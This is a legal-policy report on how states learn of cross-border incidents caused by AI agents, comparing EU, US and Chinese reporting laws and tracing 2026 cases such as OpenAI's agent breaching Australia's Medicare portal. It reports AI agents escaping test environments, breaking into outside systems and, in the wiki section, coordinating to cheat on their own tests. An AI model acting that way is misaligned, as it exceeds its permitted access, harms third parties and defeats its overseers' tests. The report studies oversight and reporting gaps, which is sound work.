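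But the agent may have finished hours earlier, leaving nothing to shut down. State C then needs the customer's name so that it can ask State A or the company what the agent did. Under the UN guidance, State B should help establish the facts, and Switzerland goes further by requiring the host state to help trace the incident. Most of the other positions focus on ending the operation, so they are less useful to State C at this stage.

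If the model ran in State D while a machine in State B executed the code, State C would see only the address in State B. State D's government would be even less likely to know, and State C would have no reason to notify it until someone examined the records in State B.

### Intrusions that nobody intended

All of this assumes that the break-in violated State C's rights, which is harder to show when nobody meant to break in. Tsvetelina van Benthem (2026) discusses this problem in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a post on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. She wrote it in October, after a series of intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those incidents involved companies, or companies and governments, and she asks what would follow if a state's own AI system did something similar. In her example, a state uses a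 model to defend itself, and the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it.

Van Benthem starts from the *Tallinn Manual*'s position that a state can violate another state's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government. She assumes that states have an obligation to respect sovereignty in cyberspace, and analyses whether this obligation contains an element of intent.

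Paying state pensions likely counts as a government function, so State C could probably satisfy the second test if intent doesn't matter. If intent does matter, State C may be unable to show that the accident was contrary to its rights, and State B could argue that the due diligence duty never arose. Van Benthem's question is about states that use AI, but the answer also affects a host state's duty regarding a private company's AI agent.

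The two national positions from the summer of 2025 give State C some support. Thailand holds that a cyber activity attributable to a state violates sovereignty if it causes, or could reasonably be expected to cause, harmful effects on systems in another state's territory. Overwriting files would probably meet that test. New Zealand requires significant harmful effects and doesn't consider every unauthorised intrusion unlawful. It also counts the activity's objective as a relevant factor, so an accident is a weaker case but isn't excluded.

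For an accident, State C would do better to rely on sovereignty than on the separate rule against intervention in another state's affairs. New Zealand treats coercive intention as a critical part of that rule, although it would sometimes infer intention from effects. Thailand would look mainly at the effects and their severity.

Making the duty to respond depend on intent would also create a practical problem. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) says it is difficult to tell whether an autonomous system's harmful effects were intended, foreseeable or accidental, since even its developers may not understand how it reached a decision. In the first hours after an intrusion, State B wouldn't know which of these applied. If its duty covered only deliberate operations, it could delay responding until intent was established, which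 might take months.

Van Benthem also discusses AI infrastructure as something for states to protect. The United Kingdom, for example, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. She notes that such designations can oblige operators under national law to reduce risks and report incidents. These reports could give State B more information, but they would usually concern threats to the data centre itself, so they might not cover an agent that does great damage in State C without disrupting the data centre.

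### What cloud providers can see

State B could learn more about its data centres by regulating the companies that run them, and Julian Luo bases a proposal on this in *From Compute to Coercion* (2026). Luo is mainly concerned with "grey-zone" operations, such as influence campaigns and surveillance, which put pressure on another state without clearly amounting to force or unlawful intervention. Domestic liability usually comes only after the harm, and international law often can't be used until somebody attributes the operation to a state. Luo therefore wants governments to act earlier, through the companies that supply the computing power.

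Under this proposal, State B would meet its due diligence duty, where it has one, by requiring cloud providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in some cases. The requirements would depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the infrastructure and the customer. The providers themselves would not owe a duty under international law.

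A cloud provider usually knows which account rented a machine, for how long, what hardware it included and how the customer paid. It can usually also record how much traffic the machine sent and to which addresses. These records could show that a particular customer's machine contacted the pensions agency at three in the morning.

They would not normally show why. The agent's web traffic is probably encrypted, and providers generally don't read the files and programs on a customer's machines, because contracts and privacy law restrict them and customers would object. Some providers also sell confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep a customer's data unreadable to the provider while the machine processes it. If the provider supplies the model as a service, it may keep the instructions and the model's replies for a while to check for abuse, and could then reconstruct much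 more.

The customer named in a provider's records may be a reseller that rents machines in bulk and passes them on, rather than the AI company that uses them. Luo's requirement to identify customers would help most if it applied to resellers too.

Even if State B had adopted all of Luo's measures before the pensions break-in, it probably would not have had an early warning. A handful of rented machines collecting public records doesn't look like high-risk activity, and a reporting rule broad enough to catch it would send State B many useless reports. The measures would have helped the next morning, though, because State B could have answered State C's notice with the company's name within hours.

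State B could introduce record-keeping and customer checks without contradicting governments that reject a duty to monitor everything, because neither measure requires anyone to read customers' data. Austria's position partly supports this, since it requires a state to have at least the basic systems and capacity to act diligently. But Austria also insists that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights, which would be a serious objection if State B made providers inspect what their customers were running.

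## National and EU laws that make AI companies report incidents

A cloud provider's records might give State B the company's name, but the fullest account of what the agent did is in the company's logs. The European Union, three US states and China have passed rules that require companies to report some AI or cyber incidents, though two of the US laws had not taken effect by December 2026. These rules determine which government the company reports to, but almost none of them determines whether that government must then tell another one.

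### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems and another for the models they are built on. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If a system harms people in both Spain and Portugal, the provider must report to the authorities in both countries.

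Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to a company wherever it is based, if its system is on the European market. The company must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where the incident "occurred". This is better read as the place of the harm than the place where the software ran, because the Act defines serious incidents by their harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The company's report therefore goes straight to the affected state, if that state is in the EU.

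The company must report once it establishes that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. It may send an incomplete report first. The national authority must immediately notify the European Commission.

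A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who receives some of these reports. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a defined class of providers now reports directly to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, under the same deadlines. These are mainly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If such a company's system caused damage in Portugal, the Portuguese authorities would depend on the AI Office to pass on the report.

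The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers very few systems until those dates.

Article 55 matters more now. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The duty again depends on whether the model is offered on the European market. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it offers such a model, so the AI Office has someone in the EU to deal with.

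Because Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, companies take their deadlines from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories in its July 2026 summary of the rules. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the root cause and the chain of events, which is most of what State C would want to know.

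Neither article obliges anyone to inform a government outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows but does not require the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A country without an agreement can't receive confidential information this way, but a short warning that contained no business secrets would presumably not need one.

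### California, New York and Illinois

Congress had not settled the matter as of September 2026, so the reporting duties for AI developers in the United States come from individual states. That month, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described new federal bills on reporting as "on the horizon".

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be very short. On the office's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was using the model internally.

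If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, doesn't require this authority to be American. A company that found its agent switching off hospital equipment in State C could reasonably conclude that it should notify State C's police. A Californian court might disagree, because the authority must also be one to which disclosure is "required by law".

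SB 53 is more restrictive about who may receive a report afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include foreign governments. The law doesn't expressly forbid an official to notify State C, but a cautious official would probably treat the list as complete and leave that to the federal government, which SB 53 doesn't require to notify anyone.

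State C couldn't get the report by asking for it either, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The office must produce an annual summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports, the state's register of such documents. The summary's figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so State C might not recognise its own incident.

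State C could report the incident to California. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and SB 53 doesn't require them to live in the state. However, Cal OES must review only the developers' reports and "may" review the others.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither was in force in December 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's will go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. METR's summary lists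 no further step for sending a report to another country.

The three laws differ in what link to the state they require. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no such limit and its drafters meant it to reach beyond California. A company that runs a model on servers in New York arguably operates it there, so the location of the servers could bring the model under the RAISE Act. In Illinois, a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there.

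OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a test. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fell below the reporting threshold that all three laws share. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

### China's cyber incident rules

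China relies mainly on a general cybersecurity rule to make AI companies report incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover AI companies as network operators. They apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China, or provides services through one there, so whether they apply depends on where the network or service is.

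China's deadlines are the shortest of any of these laws. When an incident reaches the second-lowest of four levels of severity, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report it to their sector's authority and the police. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which must report the more serious cases to the national administration within another hour. A loss of more than 5 million yuan or a leak of more than a million people's personal data is enough to reach that level, whereas California's threshold for property damage is a billion dollars.

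These rules, however, are about damage to networks in China, and their severity levels refer to China's own security, economy and public interest. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a foreign pensions agency and left the company's own systems intact, the company might have nothing to report. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services add a duty to report illegal content and illegal use by customers. But they cover services to the public in mainland China and don't mention an agent that breaks into a system on its own.

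Both sets of rules require reports to Chinese authorities but don't require those authorities to tell another government. Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, could stop a warning because it bars people who discover software flaws from giving unpublished details to organisations abroad, except the product's maker. A Chinese company that learned how its agent had got through the login page could tell the foreign firm that wrote the software, but might break the law by telling the pensions agency.

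### The reporting laws compared

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Connecting factor | Must or may the authority tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally, but the definition of high-risk systems doesn't apply yet | Providers of high-risk systems to the authority where the incident occurred; some providers to the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | EU market, then the place of the incident | May, outside the EU, under a confidentiality agreement |
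| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of models with systemic risk to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU market | May, on the same terms |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | None stated | Not mentioned; the authority may tell the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger to life | Developing or operating the model in New York | No known duty |
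| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger to life | Operating a model in Illinois, for the disclosure statement | No known duty |
| China, 2025 measures | Yes | Network operators to sector, police or cyberspace authorities | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Network or service in China | No duty |

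Under these laws, whether a company must report does not depend on where it is incorporated. The EU's law applies to companies active in its market, and China's applies to companies that use networks on its territory. California, where several of the largest developers are based, set no territorial limit in its law.

The laws are weak evidence of what states owe each other, although they are good evidence of what companies owe their regulators. They could have helped State C to prove a custom if they had ordered regulators to warn foreign governments. The EU permits sharing under confidentiality agreements, but this is, if anything, evidence against a custom, because it treats sharing as something for governments to negotiate.

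### Reporting duties in twenty other jurisdictions

Most countries are more likely to be State C than State A, because they have no frontier AI company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, surveys the rules in nineteen of them, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, and in the EU. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in June and July. They accepted only original texts, not summaries or news reports, and consulted an outside expert on each jurisdiction.

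The researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing the search, and marked doubtful cases as uncertain. Their 105 records on serious incident reporting comprise 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences. These figures count records, not countries. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany have only the EU's.

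Even the count of 27 overstates what companies must do, because six of the provisions are commitments to set up reporting arrangements that don't operate yet, and 19 name no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, the survey found no binding duty in force for a model's provider to report serious incidents. Neither of Australia's two provisions binds a private company, though its government has planned AI legislation since the Medicare breach. Under South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector, firms should report even when an AI incident hasn't occurred but may. State C needs this kind of early trigger, but the guidelines are voluntary.

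The survey leaves out defence and national security rules, and general laws that don't address the particular risks of general-purpose AI. It therefore counts Switzerland as having no duty to report AI incidents, although Swiss operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours since April 2025. A Swiss pensions agency might well have to tell its own government that somebody had broken into its systems, but the AI developer, which has the information to explain the incident, has no matching duty.

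Under every duty in the survey, a single organisation reports on what it controls, and no jurisdiction has a body responsible for combining the reports. If the same AI agent broke into systems in five countries, each government might receive one report, from the victim in its country, and mistake the break-in for an isolated case.

### Where State C hears nothing

Suppose the company that built the pensions agent is based in California and State C is outside the EU. The stopped payments haven't killed anyone, and the damage is far below a billion dollars, so SB 53 almost certainly doesn't require a report. Without a report, officials in State A don't learn of the incident and can't pass it on. The shorter 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws wouldn't help, because it applies only to incidents that qualify.

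The same company probably sells its model in Europe, in which case Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies. The Act doesn't say that a serious incident must cause harm in the EU, but it defines systemic risk by the impact on the EU market, so the company could argue that a break-in elsewhere is outside the AI Office's remit. If the company reports anyway, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit best. The AI Office could then know what caused the incident in State C while State C was still investigating, and would have no duty to tell it.

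State C does much better as an EU member. The AI Office should get the report within about five days and can make sure the national authorities have it. The company may also have to report to those authorities directly, though the words "as appropriate" make this open to dispute. Even then, pensioners could be without money for most of a week before their government learned why. If the model was still in internal testing, the company could object that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release.

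If the company is Chinese, the Chinese government probably receives no report, because the damage is abroad. If the company is Canadian, no Canadian AI law requires a report, but EU law still applies to any sufficiently powerful model it sells in the EU.

In nearly all of these versions, no company has to tell State B that an agent used a data centre there to break into another country's systems. There are two possible exceptions. If State B were China and the agent had also damaged the network it ran on, the authorities there might hear from the company. From 2027, New York's authorities might hear of a serious enough incident if the company ran the model there.

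A more serious incident would require a company report, but State C might still get no warning. Suppose the agent disables hospital equipment and injures 60 people in State C. The company would have to report to California within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if more lives were in danger. State C would get the explanation if the company chose State C's police as that authority, or if California decided to tell Washington and Washington decided to tell State C.

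### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer's home government can also seek information that it has not received under a reporting law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that summer's break-ins. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

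OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General describes the OpenAI Foundation as a Delaware corporation with its principal place of business in San Francisco. The difference doesn't matter for international law, because both states are in the United States.

California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, rather than for breaching a duty to report incidents (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its models, some involving access to personal information. The choice of claims fits a wider pattern that Newsroom America describes, in which states use consumer protection laws because AI laws don't let them demand information about anything short of a catastrophe. Legislators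 wrote those consumer protection laws to catch companies that cheat their customers, without loss of control over software in mind.

Bonta's office had already subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

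If the allegations are right, the authorities best placed to question OpenAI could not have warned other countries about many of these incidents, because they didn't have the details. The suit could force OpenAI to produce its records, and foreign governments could read whatever became public. But California is suing on behalf of its own public, and winning would not require its attorney general to tell another country that one of the 80 incidents had happened there.

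## Who told whom in the cross-border AI incidents of 2026

California is still seeking OpenAI's records of that summer's break-ins, but Australia has published some of its own correspondence about one of them, the June 2026 breach of a Medicare data portal. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age used them to build a timeline, in Australian eastern time, that is probably the most detailed public account of how news of an AI incident got from a company in one country to the government of another.

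### From the portal to the prime minister's office

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, ran a public web portal with statistics on medical spending. In June OpenAI asked an unreleased model to work as an agent and research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning on Friday 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Several other accounts date this to 18 June because it was still 18 June in California.

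Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but the company kept investigating for another four weeks. At 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at its public address for reporting security problems.

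In the five-paragraph email, OpenAI explained what the model had done and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its cybersecurity staff began dealing with the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend they tested whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's main cyber defence body, heard about the email that day (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

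The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Government staff then began to worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

On 10 September, OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia. According to the Guardian, the agency first asked the company for details on 22 September, and officials had a technical briefing with it the same day. Gallagher said in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that until that briefing, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing.

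### Where the 92 days went

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Nobody knew about it for up to 54 of those days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before Australia did, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

A notification duty would not have shortened the 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet detected the activity and so did not know there was anything to report or anyone to notify. Better monitoring might have shortened them. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

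The breach almost certainly fell below the thresholds in the American laws, so the length of their deadlines made no difference. A deadline that did apply could have removed most of the 29 days. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 15 days of discovering the breach, as California requires for the most serious incidents, Australia would have heard by 27 August. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard by 15 August.

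Australia was at least partly responsible for the final nine days. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to the public inbox. The email also described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip from a member of the public. On 14 September the agency's chief information security officer was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", although a foreign company's agent had already been inside. Even without a new duty to warn, a round-the-clock contact point like those in the nuclear accident convention would have helped, provided OpenAI had known about it.

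The pensions case assumed that the affected state would see the damage first. The Medicare breach caused almost no visible damage, because the portal kept working and no payments stopped. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. An affected state may therefore not know that an incident has happened, let alone what caused it, in which case it can't ask anyone for help.

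In other respects this was an easy case, but it still took three months. OpenAI built the model, gave it the task and held the logs, so nobody had to find the records of a customer abroad. The victim was a national agency with its own security staff.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company now believes it is better to tell them even when it has only partial information, and to make sure several parts of a government are told.

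Even after four weeks of investigation, OpenAI's notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 29 September it said in a public apology that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI may well have believed the first version when it sent it. But if a company can investigate for a month and still have to correct its account, delaying the warning gains little. This supports the approach in the nuclear convention and the aviation rules, where a state sends the information it has and adds the rest later.

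OpenAI also decided by itself which incidents were worth reporting. Its agents had reached sites of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, and OpenAI counted both as breaches. It judged that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the agent's failed attempt there came shortly before it broke into the Medicare portal, so an Australian official might have wanted to know about it.

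Anthropic, whose own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, gave evidence at the same hearing. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). His statement about notification was hypothetical and not binding, and it came from a competitor of OpenAI when OpenAI was at its least popular.

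### The prime minister's complaint

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly and had just spoken by telephone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also there. He told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that the way it had done so was also unacceptable. Kobie (2026) explains in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that he objected to OpenAI using a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly.

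OpenAI could have made that contact. The Guardian reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September. The government's first notice still came through the inbox.

OpenAI said it could not have told Australia in June or July because it did not yet know about the breach. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company discovered the breach only in August, during an extensive review of cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. This defence covers the first 54 days of the delay but not the next 29, and OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

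Albanese complained about a company. He did not accuse the United States of failing to warn Australia, although he was speaking in an American city during the UN's busiest diplomatic week. This may be because Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, as Pearlman notes, and because the United States is Australia's closest military ally. Australia may also have had no grounds for a complaint against the United States if American officials knew nothing.

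### Where the agent ran, and whether Washington knew

ABC News, Pearlman, and Smalley and Greig do not say where the computers that ran the agent were. OpenAI does much of its computing in the United States, so the United States may well have been the host state as well as the developer state, but that is a guess.

The location of the machines seems to have made no difference to what happened next. Albanese could reach Altman by phone, Australian officials could get a technical briefing, and ministers could consider criminal charges without anyone saying publicly where the machines were. A rule that placed the duty to warn on the host state would have depended on that location, which nobody involved appears to have needed to know.

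The same three accounts don't mention a warning from Washington to Canberra or indicate whether any American official knew of the breach before Albanese announced it. By itself, this is weak evidence that no warning was given, because the two countries share intelligence closely and newspapers would not normally report a private warning between agencies.

The order in which Australian officials found out is better evidence that American officials did not warn them. A warning about a hacked government website would most likely have gone to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the Cyber Security Centre. The Directorate heard from Services Australia on 15 September, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard later. If American officials had warned either of them in August, Services Australia would presumably not have needed four days to establish that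 OpenAI's email was genuine and serious. American officials may still have known and kept quiet.

American officials may not have known either. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the Hugging Face break-in, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. If state officials needed letters and a subpoena to get details of an incident that was already public, OpenAI had probably not been telling them about incidents that were not public. Federal agencies may have had better access than the states.

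If nobody in the US government knew or should have known, the United States did not break even the strictest version of the duty that governments have accepted for cyberspace. Australia and the United States disagree about whether that duty is binding, but neither had to defend its position in public, because Australia raised the matter with the company.

### A taskforce, a review and a law planned for 2027

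Australia's government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and ordered a rapid review of how the country responds to AI-related cyber incidents. The review covers what AI companies should have to report and whether existing laws are adequate. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. He also wanted to know why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach.

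The possibility of criminal charges might discourage companies from reporting breaches. OpenAI reported one that Australia might never have found, and two weeks later it faced a possible police investigation. A compulsory reporting rule reduces this problem because companies then also risk a penalty for staying silent, though only if someone later discovers the breach. Australia could also promise not to use a report against a company that makes it promptly, much as aviation investigators keep safety findings separate from questions of blame.

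Australia was already planning an AI law before it learned of the breach. In July, Albanese had announced national AI standards, to be drafted by a new Office of AI in his department, with legislation due in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On 20 August, Parliament appointed the committee that later questioned Kwon, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Australia still didn't know about the breach then, although OpenAI had known for at least eight days. The breach has given the government a reason to include incident reporting in the law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a compulsory scheme.

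Such a law would probably make the company report directly to the Australian government, wherever its servers were, so Australia would not depend on the United States to pass anything on. But it would require companies to report under Australian law, rather than require states to notify each other, and it would protect only Australia. If OpenAI's agent had gone on from the Medicare portal to a ministry in Fiji, the law might have required OpenAI to tell Australia's government but not Fiji's.

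OpenAI has promised to support the affected agencies, help pay for stronger cyber defences through a US$1 billion global fund, and set up an Australian task force, separate from the government's, to draw up recommendations. None of these promises concerns what OpenAI will tell the American government.

### Hugging Face and the German-language wiki

The Hugging Face break-in is the best known of the 2026 incidents but a doubtful example of a cross-border one, because Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American. In July, several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. OpenAI admitted that it had not known about the break-in at the time because its monitoring and alarms were poor. On 26 August, it published its findings along with reports by two outside firms (Forlini,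 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

People in other countries use Hugging Face to share models and data, so foreign governments had an interest in what had happened, and they could learn about it from the news. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a page on what an OpenAI test, apparently this one, meant for cyber defence. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but the Directorate did not hear about that until seven weeks after it published the page. The National (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had called in the week of 24 July for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation.

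In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. They used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on the tests OpenAI was giving them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company did not say what it had known or when, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

It is also unclear which state was affected. Germany is the obvious candidate because the site was in German, but a German-language wiki could have an owner in Austria and a server in Finland. Each of those countries could call itself affected, but without an injury, theft or broken service, none would have much to complain about.

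OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that its models had acted against human intentions, and the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code that OpenAI has signed. The label a company's staff choose in the first days may therefore determine whether any government hears about an incident. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that the company was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies" around the world. It is not known whether a German agency was one of them, or whether it heard about the wiki before Reuters did.

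In all three of OpenAI's cases, someone else made the incident public first. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face incident, a news agency reported the wiki incident, and the head of a foreign government announced the Medicare incident.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July Anthropic announced that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, and by September it had disclosed a fourth case, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At the end of September, Smalley and Greig reported that Anthropic had not named the organisations.

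There are good reasons for leaving out the victims' names. A victim may not want the publicity, and other attackers may try the same route before the victim has closed it. But without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the cases crossed a border. If a victim was abroad, its government would have learned from Anthropic's announcement only that an unnamed organisation in an unspecified country had been affected.

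Two other American developers have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Developer state | Host state | Affected state | Who discovered it | Who told whom | Delay | Warning between governments |
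|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | United States | Unknown, possibly the United States | Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI told Services Australia, which told the national cyber agency | 83 days to the email, then 9 to the prime minister's office | None known |
| Hugging Face, July | United States | Unknown | United States, and perhaps others | Unclear; Hugging Face announced it first | Hugging Face told the public, then OpenAI confirmed | OpenAI confirmed after 5 days | None known |
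| German-language wiki | United States | Unknown | Probably Germany | Unknown; Reuters reported it first | Reuters told the public, then OpenAI confirmed | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic's four cases | United States | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic told the public | Unknown | None known |
| Meta's case | United States | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Meta confirmed it publicly | Unknown | None known |
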